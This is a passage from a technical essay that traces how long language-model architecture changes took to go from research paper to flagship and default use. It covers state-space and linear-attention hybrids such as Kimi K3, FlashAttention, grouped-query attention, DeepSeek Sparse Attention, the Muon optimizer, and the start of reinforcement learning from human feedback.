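Below about 700 tokens, the fixed state takes more memory than the MLA cache it replaces. At a million tokens, the hybrid design saves three quarters of the memory, and the 24 attention layers use nearly all of what is left. The saving would look larger against ordinary attention, since an uncompressed cache of the same shape would take more than forty times as much memory per layer as MLA's. SSMs have had to compete with attention while attention's own memory use was falling.

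Speed also depends on length. *Mamba-3 Part 1* timed models of about 1.5 billion parameters processing 128 texts at a time on one chip. To read 512 tokens and write another 512 for each text, a transformer took 4.5 seconds and Mamba-3 took 4.4. With 16,384 tokens read and 16,384 written, the transformer took 977 seconds and Mamba-3 took 141. But for reading alone, the transformer was faster at every length tested. Fixed-state layers therefore help most when a model writes a lot. Hardly anybody needed to generate text that long in 2021, but models wrote far more once developers began to train them to reason at length and work as agents, which probably explains part of the timing of the adoption.

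A fixed-size state has poor recall. Suppose the state holds a value v₁ under one key and v₂ under another, with an angle θ between the keys. A read with the first key returns v₁ + cos θ × v₂. If the keys are perpendicular, the second term is zero. At 60 degrees, the result includes half of v₂. A 128-dimensional space can hold only 128 perpendicular keys, so a head that stores more than 128 items can't retrieve all of them without interference. Softmax attention avoids this problem because it keeps a separate entry for every token.

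Bae and colleagues, mostly at Meta, measured the effect in models with about a billion parameters. Trained on the same 60 billion tokens, a pure Mamba-2 model had almost the same prediction error as a transformer, 2.758 against 2.750. They then trained each design with the same amount of computation and fine-tuned the models on specific tasks. Mamba-2 scored 13.1 to the transformer's 20.6 on summarizing long government reports, and 36.5 to 51.9 on a trivia test, although it did slightly better than the transformer on questions about a short passage. A forecaster who looked only at average prediction error would have missed this weakness.

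Hybrid models remedy this problem by keeping some softmax attention layers for exact lookup. Bae and colleagues' hybrid, with two attention layers and eleven Mamba-2 layers, scored 19.6 on the report summaries and 51.7 on the trivia test, so the two attention layers recovered nearly all of the loss.

### From Jamba to Kimi K3

| First offered | Model and developer | Total parameters | Fixed-state layer | Fixed-state layers per attention layer |
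|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Jamba, AI21 Labs | 52 billion | Mamba | 7 |
| July 2024 | Codestral Mamba, Mistral | 7 billion | Mamba-2 | No attention |
| August 2024 | Falcon Mamba, Technology Innovation Institute | 7 billion | Mamba | No attention |
| January 2025 | MiniMax-01, MiniMax | 456 billion | Lightning Attention | 7 |
| February 2025 | Hunyuan-TurboS, Tencent | 560 billion | Mamba-2 | About 8 |
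| September 2025 | Qwen3-Next, Alibaba | 80 billion | Gated DeltaNet | 3 |
| October 2025 | Granite 4.0, IBM | Up to 32 billion | Mamba-2 | 9 |
| October 2025 | Kimi Linear, Moonshot | 48 billion | KDA | About 3 |
| December 2025 | Nemotron 3 Nano, Nvidia | About 30 billion | Mamba-2 | About 4 |
| February 2026 | Qwen3.5, Alibaba | 397 billion | Gated DeltaNet | 3 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3, Moonshot | 2.8 trillion | KDA | About 3 |
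| October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot | 2.8 trillion | KDA | About 3 |

The Israeli company AI21 Labs released Jamba less than four months after the Mamba paper, but most developers did not follow for more than a year. In the Interconnects essay *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*, Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI attributes the slow start to tricky implementations, poor open-source tools and models that did less well when scaled up. Models without attention stayed small. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi combined Mamba with attention in its later Falcon-H1 family, and Mistral kept attention in its flagship models.

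MiniMax, a Chinese company, went furthest early on in replacing softmax attention, but later returned to it. MiniMax-01 used Lightning Attention, a kind of linear attention, in seven of every eight layers, and the company built a reasoning model on the same design in June 2025. In October 2025 it released MiniMax M2, which uses full softmax attention in every layer.

The company's engineers explained the change publicly. In their small tests, hybrids had matched full attention on the standard benchmarks, but in larger models they fell behind on questions that require several steps of reasoning. The engineers had no low-compute test that would have predicted this. They also found the software immature. The recurrent state needed higher numerical precision than a KV cache, and some common ways to cut serving costs, such as reusing the computation for an opening that many conversations share,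 did not yet work with it. Testing at a larger scale revealed a weakness in the hybrids, whereas the transformer's advantage over the LSTM had grown with size.

IBM may also have returned to using attention in every layer. Granite 4.0 used attention in one layer out of ten, but the 30-billion-parameter Granite 4.1 stores keys and values in all 64 layers (see the cache calculation in the previous section).

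Moonshot published Kimi Linear, a trial model much smaller than its flagship, Kimi K2, in the same week that MiniMax released M2. In July 2026 Moonshot used the design in K3, which Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, describes as essentially a scaled-up production version of Kimi Linear. Alibaba had earlier tried a similar design in Qwen3-Next, which had 36 Gated DeltaNet layers and 12 attention layers. Five months later, Qwen3.5 brought the same three-to-one pattern to Alibaba's main model line. With only two cases, the evidence is limited, but a mid-sized trial model from a company with a much larger flagship seems a better sign that a method will soon be used in flagships than the paper on the method.

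K3.1 Pro reached users in October 2026, and Moonshot published its parameters on November 4. It keeps all 69 KDA layers and changes only the 24 MLA attention layers, whose computation per token grew with the length of the text. These now use DeepSeek Sparse Attention, in which each query reads at most 2,048 selected tokens. The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro; plans full model weights release* reports that K3.1 Pro also had far more computation in the later stages of training, so its better scores are not evidence for either kind of layer.

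Other developers have taken up KDA. Raschka's *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* lists Solar Open 2, a 250-billion-parameter model from the South Korean company Upstage that uses three KDA layers for every attention layer. GLM-5.3-Flash, another 2026 model, also mixes KDA with attention. But hybrids have not become the default. Laguna S 2.1 and Motif-3-Beta, both released the same week as Solar Open 2, use forms of softmax attention throughout, as does Meta's Muse Glimmer.

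### Controlled comparisons

Developers' own figures for finished models are weak evidence of what fixed-state layers contribute. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) claims that K3 turns computation into performance about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, but it credits KDA together with a new way of connecting layers, sparser experts and better data. Ant Group reports that Ling 2.5, a hybrid, has 3.5 times the throughput of Kimi K2, but as Raschka points out, that figure compares two entire systems. Isolating the effect of the layers requires models that differ in little else.

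Zhang and colleagues trained three such models, each with 48 billion total and 3 billion active parameters, on the same 1.4 trillion tokens. One used MLA in every layer, another had three Gated DeltaNet layers for each MLA layer, and the third used KDA in place of Gated DeltaNet.

| Test | MLA only | Gated DeltaNet hybrid | KDA hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 47.2 | 47.9 | 51.0 |
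| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 83.7 | 81.7 | 83.9 |
| EvalPlus (code) | 59.5 | 63.1 | 60.2 |
| RULER (finding facts in long texts) | 81.3 | 80.5 | 84.3 |
| Frames (questions that combine several documents) | 60.5 | 58.7 | 58.8 |
| Average of the long-text tests | 52.2 | 51.2 | 54.5 |

The KDA hybrid did better on most tests, while using up to 75% less KV cache and generating text up to six times as fast at a million tokens. Some of the differences in test results are small enough to be noise, and the researchers had an interest in the outcome because the new layer was theirs. But in a separate set of smaller runs, they tuned the training settings for the MLA models and reused them unchanged for the hybrids, which should have favoured MLA.

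The ratio of layers also mattered. Perplexity on held-out text was 5.65 with three KDA layers per attention layer, 5.70 with seven, 5.82 with fifteen, and 5.77 with attention alone. MiniMax's bad experience was with a seven-to-one design whose recurrent layers lacked the delta rule, so it may not apply to K3. But the KDA hybrid was slightly worse than full attention on Frames, which tests roughly the skill that MiniMax found lacking. The weakness is hard to see at full size. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists scores on AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents, of 74.7 for K3, 73.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 70.0 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

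Bae and colleagues, who had no layer of their own to promote, compared models given equal training computation. Their billion-parameter hybrid of Mamba-2 and attention had a prediction error of 2.716, against 2.750 for the transformer and 2.736 for pure Mamba-2. A version that split each of a few layers between attention heads and Mamba-2 heads did better still, at 2.709. Among the ratios they compared, equal numbers of attention and Mamba-2 layers gave the lowest error, but they recommend about one attention layer for every five Mamba-2 layers because that is much more efficient to run. Models with attention layers at the front did worse than either pure design.

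However, the same experiment tested a much simpler alternative, a transformer in which most layers attend only to a short window of recent text. It reached 2.724, and by this measure it achieved about three quarters of the layer-by-layer hybrid's improvement without any recurrence. This approach, which Google's Gemma 4 uses, gives developers a good reason not to use fixed-state layers.

The Allen Institute's *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) bears on that choice. It started from Olmo 3, a transformer with 7 billion parameters and window attention in three quarters of its layers, replaced the window layers with Gated DeltaNet, and trained the result on up to 6 trillion tokens. The hybrid matched Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49% fewer tokens, making it about twice as efficient. It matched Olmo 3's prediction error with 35% fewer tokens, a gain of about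 1.5 times. Lambert's "about 2X" corresponds to the MMLU figure.

At the end of this first stage, the hybrid was better at mathematics and multiple-choice questions and worse at code. After a second stage on selected data, it led in all the main categories, but Merrill and colleagues had used a slightly different mixture of data and twice the batch size for that stage, so the comparison isn't clean. The largest gain was on RULER with texts of 64,000 tokens, where Olmo 3 scored 70.9 and the hybrid scored 85.0. The hybrid scored 76.9 when its text length was extended by the same method as Olmo 3's. So more than half of the difference came from a new extension method, though Merrill and colleagues think this method suits hybrids especially well.

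They also compared designs at several smaller sizes. Lambert reports that a Gated DeltaNet hybrid came first, followed by pure Gated DeltaNet, the transformer, a Mamba-2 hybrid and pure Mamba-2, and that the gaps persisted as the models grew. This conflicts with Bae and colleagues, whose Mamba-2 hybrid beat the transformer. The two experiments used different baselines and training data, and neither settles whether Mamba-2 hybrids are better than transformers.

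If the Allen Institute's ranking is right, the SSM layers available in 2024 were no better than attention for the same training computation, and the delta rule made later ones better. The developers who ignored SSMs that year would have had a sound reason. Merrill and colleagues offer an explanation for the improvement. Their version of Gated DeltaNet can track a situation through a long series of updates, such as the values of variables in a running program, and they show that neither a transformer nor Mamba can do this reliably.

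### Post-training and software

To turn a good base model into a product, developers train it further to follow instructions and to reason, and they need software that runs it cheaply. Olmo Hybrid had trouble with both. After further training with the recipe that had worked for Olmo 3, it scored higher on tests of knowledge but lower on extended reasoning. Lambert's best guess is that the recipe was at fault, because much of its training text was written by stronger models, and a model with a different design may learn better from text from different models. But MiniMax also reported a loss in multi-step reasoning, so the layers could be the cause instead.

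The software had larger problems. In vLLM, a widely used program for running models, the kernels for Gated DeltaNet were much less developed than those for attention. The hybrid needed two special settings to avoid numerical errors that sharply lowered its scores. These settings slowed it so much that reinforcement learning took more computation than for the ordinary Olmo 3, even though a main attraction of the design was saving memory on long outputs. In early 2026, Lambert expected the tools to need another three to six months.

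Many conversations begin with the same text, such as a long set of instructions or a company's code. A server for an ordinary transformer stores the keys and values of that shared opening once, and each conversation adds its own after them. KDA overwrites its state at every token, so the first conversation to continue would destroy the shared copy. SGLang therefore keeps a read-only snapshot of the state and gives each conversation a private copy to overwrite. Moonshot contributed its own implementation to vLLM. Reuse matters commercially to Moonshot, which says that its service reuses stored text for more than 90% of the input in coding work. It charges $0.30 per million tokens for reused input and $3.00 for new input.

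Moonshot also adapted the layer to the chips by preventing decay factors in K3 from falling below about 0.007. This limit keeps the numbers in a range where the kernel can use the chip's fastest matrix units throughout. Mamba-2 involved a similar compromise, which reduced A to a single number. Much of the lag between publishing a recurrence and using it in a flagship model was spent on this kind of work, which a company running a large service has more reason to fund than a university group does.

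### How the endpoints change the lag

| Starting paper | End point | Milestone | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4, October 2021 | Jamba, March 2024 | First release | 2 years 5 months |
| S4, October 2021 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Flagship use at Moonshot | 4 years 8½ months |
| Mamba, December 2023 | Jamba, March 2024 | First release | Just under 4 months |
| Mamba, December 2023 | Hunyuan-TurboS, February 2025 | Flagship use at Tencent | 1 year 3 months |
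| Gated DeltaNet, December 2024 | Qwen3-Next, September 2025 | First release | 9 months |
| Gated DeltaNet, December 2024 | Qwen3.5, February 2026 | Flagship use at Alibaba | 1 year 2 months |
| Kimi Linear, October 2025 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Flagship use at Moonshot | 8½ months |

Even these figures depend on what counts as a release or as proof at scale. Gu and Dao put their test models online with the Mamba paper, so the lag from Mamba to first release is zero if those models count. The first proof at scale could be their 2.8-billion-parameter model or Jamba. All the lags to default use are still right-censored.

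Measuring the lag from S4 to K3 also assumes that KDA is a state space model. It is one in the broad sense that it carries a fixed-size state forward and updates it at each token. Zhang and colleagues also show that its update is a restricted case of the diagonal-plus-correction form used in S4, although S4 used the same matrix for every token. In the narrow sense, KDA belongs to a different family. SemiAnalysis (2026) traces it from linear attention through DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet, with no step through S4. Its decay factor resembles the one in Mamba-2, however, so it has features of both families. The terminology doesn't settle how to classify KDA, because Zhang and colleagues call Mamba-2 a kind of linear attention, and Lambert calls all of these layers recurrent networks.

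If state space models are defined narrowly, 4 years 8½ months is not the lag of any method, because K3's history begins with either linear attention in June 2020, six years before its release, or Gated DeltaNet, 19 months before. State space models proper reached flagship use at Tencent and are in Nvidia's Nemotron 3 and some of IBM's models, but not in K3. A forecaster in 2021 would have been right to predict that most layers in the largest open model of 2026 would carry a fixed-size state, but wrong to predict that the model would contain S4. The broader prediction needed a lag of about five years, and a forecaster could have made it before anyone had designed the layer that fulfilled it. For a specific new layer in a family that developers already know how to train and serve, recent cases suggest a lag of 8 to 15 months from paper to flagship use. But this range comes only from layers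 that succeeded, and developers can drop a layer even after using it in a flagship, as MiniMax did.

A closed developer may also have used the approach in a flagship model earlier. Lambert estimated a roughly 50% chance that one of the three leading closed models is recurrent, but called this a total guess.

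## Changes that fit into an existing model: attention kernels, sparse attention and optimizers

Most of Kimi K3's layers are a new kind, but developers can also improve a transformer while changing little of it. They can compute the same attention with a faster kernel, share keys and values among heads, have each token attend to fewer earlier tokens, or train with a different optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the model's parameters during training. One example of each reached a leading developer's main model line within two to nine months of publication, much faster than mixture of experts did.

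The newsletter Petros Rooted Layers proposed a rule for such lags in December 2025. Its author, lambpetros, in *What Actually Works*, sorts changes by what a developer has to rebuild, and gives a time from paper to standard practice for each kind:

- 12 to 18 months for changes to the weights only. The developer edits the model's definition and waits for the next training run. The example is grouped-query attention.
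- 24 to 30 months for new kernels, which have to pass from research code into a library, then into a stable release of a framework, and then into production. The example is FlashAttention.
- 36 to 48 months for changes to serving systems, such as spreading a model's experts over many machines. The example is the mixture of experts.

"Default use" here means roughly standard practice. The essay also names two findings that would refute the rule: a new kernel becoming standard practice within twelve months of its paper, and a change to serving systems spreading within one retraining cycle.

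### FlashAttention

A graphics chip has a large, slow memory and a small, fast one. Nvidia's A100 has 40 to 80 gigabytes of main memory, which delivers 1.5 to 2 terabytes per second. Each of its 108 processing units has 192 kilobytes of on-chip memory, and together these deliver about 19 terabytes per second. An ordinary attention program spends most of its time moving data to and from main memory. It computes the scores for all pairs of tokens and writes them to main memory, reads them back to apply the softmax, writes the weights out, and reads those back to average the values.

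*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) splits the queries, keys and values into blocks small enough for on-chip memory, so it never has to store the full table of scores in main memory. The softmax divides by a sum over all the scores in a row, but the program processes only one block at a time. It therefore keeps a running sum and the largest score so far, and rescales the sum and the partial output whenever it finds a larger score.

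Suppose a row's first block has scores 2 and 1, and its second block has a score of 3. After the first block, the largest score is 2 and the sum is e⁰ + e⁻¹ = 1.368. The second block raises the largest score to 3, so the program multiplies the old sum by e⁻¹, which gives 0.503, and adds e⁰ = 1 for the new score. The total is 1.503, the same as if it had processed all three scores together.

Training needs the attention weights again to calculate how to adjust the parameters, and FlashAttention recomputes them instead of storing them. In a test with a medium-sized GPT-2 on an A100, this raised the number of operations from 66.6 to 75.2 billion, but memory traffic fell from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and running time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. Many earlier methods had reduced the number of operations by approximating attention, but Dao and colleagues observe that these often saved no time and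 had not been widely adopted. A forecaster who ranked methods by operation count would have placed FlashAttention below both these approximations and standard attention.

FlashAttention also made longer inputs practical. With it, a transformer beat chance for the first time on the 16,384-pixel path test, reaching 61.4% accuracy. S4 had solved that test the year before.

FlashAttention produces the same result as ordinary attention apart from rounding, so developers can use it with existing models. Even so, lambpetros counts 24 months from the paper's publication in May 2022 to standard practice. In that timeline, the programming library PyTorch integrated FlashAttention-2 in January 2024, and Llama 3, Gemma 2, Phi-3 and others relied on such kernels by May 2024.

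PyTorch (2023) announced version 2.0 of the library, which included FlashAttention, on 15 March 2023. That was less than ten months after the paper, so the middle date is wrong for FlashAttention itself. Earlier versions had required separate packages for it. Version 2.0 automatically chose the best attention implementation for the user's hardware, although the function was still labelled beta. The January 2024 release upgraded the function to FlashAttention-2, which PyTorch credits with making it about twice as fast. FlashAttention-2 had been published in July 2023, so it took six months to get into the library.

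Developers of large models adopted FlashAttention without waiting for the library to include it. Meta's first Llama models, published in February 2023, used an attention kernel whose backward pass (the half that computes the adjustments) came from FlashAttention. MosaicML's MPT and the Technology Innovation Institute's Falcon, both from the middle of 2023, also used FlashAttention. That puts default use at about mid-2023, roughly a year after the paper and half the time the rule allows. The date can't be exact because a model's parameters don't show which kernel was used. Even for open-weight models, the only evidence is what the developer chose to report.

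The rule's main example of slow kernel adoption is therefore close to the counterexample its author asked for. Whether it qualifies depends on what "standard" means. The kernel became available by default in the main library in under ten months, but it took about twelve to be used in most new flagship models.

### Grouped-query attention

A transformer generating text reads the whole KV cache for every new token, so a smaller cache saves time as well as memory. In the original design, each attention head has its own keys and values. In November 2019, Noam Shazeer proposed multi-query attention, in which the heads in a layer keep their own queries but share one set of keys and values. Google's PaLM used it in 2022, but many other models did not.

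One reason was model quality. Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023) report in *GQA* that the models they trained from scratch with multi-query attention had frequent jumps in prediction error and failed altogether when fine-tuned on long inputs. Their alternative, grouped-query attention, divides the heads into groups and gives each group one set of keys and values. It is identical to multi-query attention when there is only one group, and to the original design when every head has its own group.

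*RefineKV* (2026) lists the dimensions needed to calculate the saving for Llama 3.1 8B: 32 layers, 32 query heads, 8 sets of keys and values per layer, and 128 two-byte numbers in each key and each value. The cache takes 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 × 2 bytes, or 128 kibibytes, per token.

| Sets of keys and values per layer | Cache per token | Cache for 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 32 (one per head) | 512 KiB | 64 GiB |
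| 8 (the actual model) | 128 KiB | 16 GiB |
| 1 (multi-query) | 16 KiB | 2 GiB |

The parameters take another 16 gigabytes. With one set per head, a single full-length conversation would not fit on a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, but the actual model needs less than half of that. In Llama 2's 70-billion-parameter version, 64 heads share 8 sets, which cuts the memory needed for the sets by a factor of eight.

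Ainslie and colleagues also showed how to convert a finished model by averaging the key and value parameters within each group, then continuing training for 5% of the original number of steps. They tested this on T5-XXL, the 11-billion-parameter model that had shown that transformers work at scale.

| Version of T5-XXL | Seconds per sample | Average score on seven tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One set of keys and values per head | 1.51 | 47.2 |
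| Eight groups | 0.28 | 47.1 |
| Multi-query | 0.24 | 46.6 |

Eight groups gave nearly all of the speed gain with almost no loss of quality. However, five of the seven tasks were summarization, scored by word overlap with a reference summary, a measure Ainslie and colleagues call flawed. They also lacked the computing power to train a grouped model from scratch for comparison.

The paper appeared in May 2023. In July, Meta released *Llama 2* (2023) with grouped-query attention in its largest version, so the lag from paper to flagship use was two months. Meta had almost certainly settled on the design before the paper was public, because the 70-billion-parameter model took 1.72 million chip-hours to train, or 36 days on 2,000 chips, and the chat version then needed several more months of work. Ainslie and colleagues note that Markus Rabe had independently developed the same method and published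 code for it, so the idea was in circulation. When several groups find a method at about the same time, the lag from the first paper understates how long the idea took to reach a product.

Llama 2's two smaller versions kept one set of keys and values per head. Mistral's first model adopted groups in September 2023, and Llama 3 used them at every size in April 2024, which is a fair date for default use. The lag is 11 months from the grouped-query attention paper, just below the rule's range of 12 to 18, and four years and five months from the 2019 multi-query attention paper. The later start is better for most purposes because the 2019 version had a defect that kept developers away, but a forecaster in 2020 would have had only the 2019 paper.

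### Sparse attention and the indexer

With both of these methods, the model still compares every token with every earlier token. Sparse attention skips most of these comparisons. The simplest kind uses a fixed pattern, such as a window of recent text. In 2022, Dao and colleagues wrote a kernel for fixed patterns that ran two to four times as fast as FlashAttention. But a fixed pattern may leave out text the model needs. In newer methods, the model learns which parts of the text to attend to.

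DeepSeek published *Native Sparse Attention* in February 2025. The method compresses earlier text into coarse summaries and uses them to choose which passages to process in full. A 27-billion-parameter model trained this way matched or beat one with full attention on the company's tests, and ran much faster on texts of 64,000 tokens. In September 2025, DeepSeek released its first model with learned selection, V3.2-Exp, which used a simpler mechanism, DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA).

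DSA adds a small component, the indexer, to each attention layer. For the current token, it gives every earlier token s a score:

I(s) = w₁ · ReLU(q₁ · kₛ) + w₂ · ReLU(q₂ · kₛ) + … + w_H · ReLU(q_H · kₛ)

Each q is a short query from one of the indexer's H heads, and kₛ is a short key that the indexer stores for token s. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and the weights w depend on the current token. The layer keeps the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores and runs ordinary softmax attention only on those. At the 100,000th token, those make up about 2% of the text so far.

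The indexer still has to score all 100,000. Each score takes little compute, but the total grows with the square of the text's length. The cost described in lambpetros, which grows only in proportion to the length, covers the attention step but not the indexer.

DSA doesn't shrink the cache either, because a token skipped now may be selected later. The cache actually grows, because the indexer stores its own keys. In Kimi K3.1 Pro, 24 layers each store 128 extra two-byte numbers per token, which comes to 6 kibibytes. Raschka lists 33 kibibytes per token for K3.1 Pro and 27 for K3, which had no indexer. Sparse reading can still save memory on the chip. *LeanSparse* (2026) describes a serving system that keeps only the indexer's keys there and moves the main keys and values to the host computer's cheaper memory. A GLM model of June 2026 runs the indexer once and reuses its choices in the next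 three layers.

DeepSeek made V3.2-Exp by converting an existing model. It first trained only the indexer, to imitate the weights that full attention produced. It then switched the selection on and trained the whole model on about 940 billion more tokens, about 6% of the 14.8 trillion used for the original V3. That share is close to the 5% that Ainslie and colleagues needed for grouped-query attention. Moonshot likewise converted K3's 24 full-attention layers to DSA after the model's main training. Because conversion took so little training, developers could adopt sparse attention without waiting for their next full training run.

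The Chinese company Z.ai adopted DSA in its flagship model, GLM-5, in February 2026, less than five months after V3.2-Exp and a year after the paper on Native Sparse Attention. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) suggests that Z.ai wanted to cut the cost of processing long texts. MiniMax, which had given up linear attention in 2025, used its own kind of sparse attention in 57 of the 60 layers of MiniMax M3 in June 2026. DeepSeek, meanwhile, kept changing its method. According to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), half of the long-range layers in its V4-Flash select up to 512 entries from a compressed cache, and the rest read a cache compressed 128 to 1.

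### Did sparse attention become standard within a year?

Raschka's catalogue of open-weight models is complete enough for a rough count. From January to the end of September 2026, it lists 28 models with more than 250 billion parameters, and 11 of them select tokens with DSA or a related method. Of the 12 such models it lists for October and November, 7 do. The other five include Meta's 816-billion-parameter model from October, which combines windowed attention with full attention. Some entries are updates of others, so they don't all reflect independent decisions.

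Learned sparse attention was not yet standard one year after V3.2-Exp came out on 29 September 2025. It reached a bare majority 12 to 14 months after that release, which was 20 to 21 months after the Native Sparse Attention paper. If only models with DSA itself count, it is still in the minority, at 5 of the 12. Sparse attention therefore does not refute the rule by the test for kernel-level changes.

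But sparse attention doesn't fit the rule's forecast either. Both lags are shorter than the 24 to 30 months forecast for a kernel. The essay's summary of its timeline groups large-scale sparse attention with mixture of experts, among changes that take closer to three years, which puts the forecast even further off. The other test, a serving-level change that spreads in a single retraining cycle, is hard to apply because the essay doesn't define the cycle. But the essay equates about 12 months with "one or two retraining cycles", and by that measure sparse attention comes very close to refuting the rule.

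DSA's adoption also counts against part of the reasoning behind the rule. According to lambpetros, attempts to approximate attention failed because researchers would not give up exact attention. DSA is approximate, but developers adopted it in their flagship models once a trained indexer kept the loss in quality small.

### Muon

Most large language models up to 2024 were trained with Adam or its close relative AdamW, which dates from 2017 and was used for *Llama 2*. Both optimizers adjust each parameter separately, averaging its recent gradients (how much the error changes as the parameter changes) and dividing by their typical size.

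Muon, which Keller Jordan and collaborators described in a blog post in December 2024, treats a layer's whole table of parameters as one object. It averages recent gradients into an update matrix M, which linear algebra can split into three parts:

M = U Σ Vᵀ

The columns of U and V are directions, and Σ holds a strength for each matching pair. A few strengths are usually much larger than the rest, so an ordinary update moves the layer mostly in a few directions. Muon sets all the strengths to about one, which makes the update roughly UVᵀ. An update that would have moved the layer by 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another then moves it by about the same amount in both, so the layer also learns from patterns that produce only weak gradients.

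Computing U and V exactly would be slow. Muon scales the matrix down and passes it five times through a polynomial that needs only matrix multiplications. The effect on each strength s is

s → 3.4445 s − 4.7750 s³ + 2.0315 s⁵

A strength of 0.1 becomes 0.34, then 0.99, 0.71, 1.11 and finally 0.71. The result is only roughly one, but Jordan found this good enough.

Muon first attracted attention in October 2024, when it set records in a public contest to train a small GPT-2 as fast as possible. In February 2025 Moonshot tested it at larger scale on Moonlight, a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, and reported that Muon needed about half as much computation as AdamW. In July 2025, seven months after the blog post describing Muon, the company released its trillion-parameter flagship, Kimi K2, trained with a modified Muon that also stops attention scores from growing out of control.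 Z.ai used Muon for GLM-4.5 the same month. Like a kernel, an optimizer leaves no clear mark on the finished parameters, so nobody can tell from open weights when Muon became a default choice.

New optimizers may speed up training much less than claimed. Earlier papers had reported that they were 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen et al., 2025) compared ten optimizers, using models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters and several amounts of training data, and found that many of the earlier comparisons had used poor settings for AdamW. On a model with about 100 million parameters, correcting one setting in a widely copied recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast, as large a gain as any claimed for its rivals. Some papers had also compared models partway through training, when the optimizers' ranking can still change.

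When every optimizer was carefully tuned, the best ones, including Muon, still trained models faster than AdamW, but their speedup fell from about 1.4 times at 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, by contrast, grew with scale. If the decline continued, little of the speedup would remain at the size of Kimi K2.

Nobody has published a direct test at that size, because it would mean training a trillion-parameter model twice. K2 is evidence that Muon is stable in a very large run, but not that AdamW would have done worse. The gain at full scale remains uncertain, because Moonshot had already invested in Muon when it made its estimate, and Wen and colleagues stopped at models about a thousandth the size of K2 by total parameters.

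It makes sense for developers to adopt Muon quickly even if the gain is small, because it changes only the training code and the finished model runs on the same servers as before. A 1.1-fold speedup saves about 9% of the computation, which is worthwhile in a run that costs millions of dollars. So forecasters can infer little about how much more capable a flagship model will be from its developer's choice of optimizer.

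### How much of the rule survives

| | FlashAttention | Grouped-query attention | Learned sparse attention | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | May 2022 | May 2023 | February 2025 | December 2024 (post) |
| Proof at scale | February 2023 (Llama) | May 2023 (T5-XXL) | February 2025 | February 2025 (Moonlight) |
| First release | February 2023 (Llama) | July 2023 (Llama 2) | September 2025 (V3.2-Exp) | February 2025 (Moonlight) |
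| Flagship use | February 2023 (Llama) | July 2023 (Llama 2) | September 2025 (V3.2-Exp) | July 2025 (Kimi K2) |
| Default use | About mid-2023 | About April 2024 | October or November 2026, narrowly | Unknown |
| Lag, paper to flagship use | 9 months | 2 months | 7 months | 7 months |
| Lag, paper to default use | About 1 year | 11 months | 20 to 21 months | Unknown |

The rule's broad claim is still plausible that changes take longer when they disturb more of the surrounding software. Mixture of experts, for example, took far longer than anything in the table. But with the correct dates for FlashAttention, the difference in lag between changes to weights and changes to kernels disappears, since FlashAttention and grouped-query attention both took about a year.

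The month ranges deserve little trust because each rests on one main example, which can't show how much lags vary within a category. They also depend on the choice of starting paper. For mixture of experts, lambpetros gets about 36 months by starting from the Switch Transformer in January 2021 and ending with models released from late 2023 on. The lag from the 2017 paper to default use is about eight years. The kernel test is also lenient, since a kernel that became standard in 15 months would contradict the forecast of 24 to 30 months without counting as a refutation.

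Whether an existing model can adopt a change with little retraining seems a more useful sign of fast deployment than the category of change. FlashAttention needed no retraining, and grouped-query and sparse attention needed about 5% of the original training. Easy conversion isn't sufficient, however. Work in 2022 showed how to turn finished dense models into mixtures of experts, and Ainslie and colleagues took their method for converting models to grouped-query attention from it, but mixtures of experts still spread slowly because they were awkward to serve.

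For a new change that developers can add to an existing model and serve with modest extra work, these cases support a forecast of under a year from paper to first flagship use and one to two years to default use, provided the change is adopted at all. All four changes in the table were adopted. The table omits the many attention approximations and optimizers that developers tried and dropped in the same years, because they have no adoption dates.

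## Reasoning trained by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers made models much better at mathematics and programming, whereas the attention and optimizer changes in the last section mostly made them cheaper to train or run. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 9.3% of the problems on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, and it solved 74.4%. The main ideas had been public for about two and a half years by then, but a Chinese company took only four more months to match o1.

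In reinforcement learning, a program tries something, receives a score called the reward, and adjusts its parameters so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The developer needs only a way to score behaviour, not examples of good behaviour. With language models, the scores first came from people's preferences.

### From human preferences to ChatGPT

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, worked on tasks for which it is hard to write a scoring rule, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip. They showed people two video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. They then trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the choices. If it gives the clips total scores of r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first clip is

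P = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

People should prefer a clip 73% of the time when the reward model scores it one point higher than the other clip. The robot trained on the reward model's scores, so people had to judge less than 1% of what it did. Teaching it to do a backflip took about an hour of their time.

That paper appeared in June 2017, the same month as the transformer paper. OpenAI researchers applied the method to language models in September 2019, to make them continue a text in a given style. A year later they used it to train models with billions of parameters to write summaries. In March 2022, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended it to requests of all kinds. Their models, called InstructGPT, went through three steps:

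1. Contractors wrote good answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked the model's answers to about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings.
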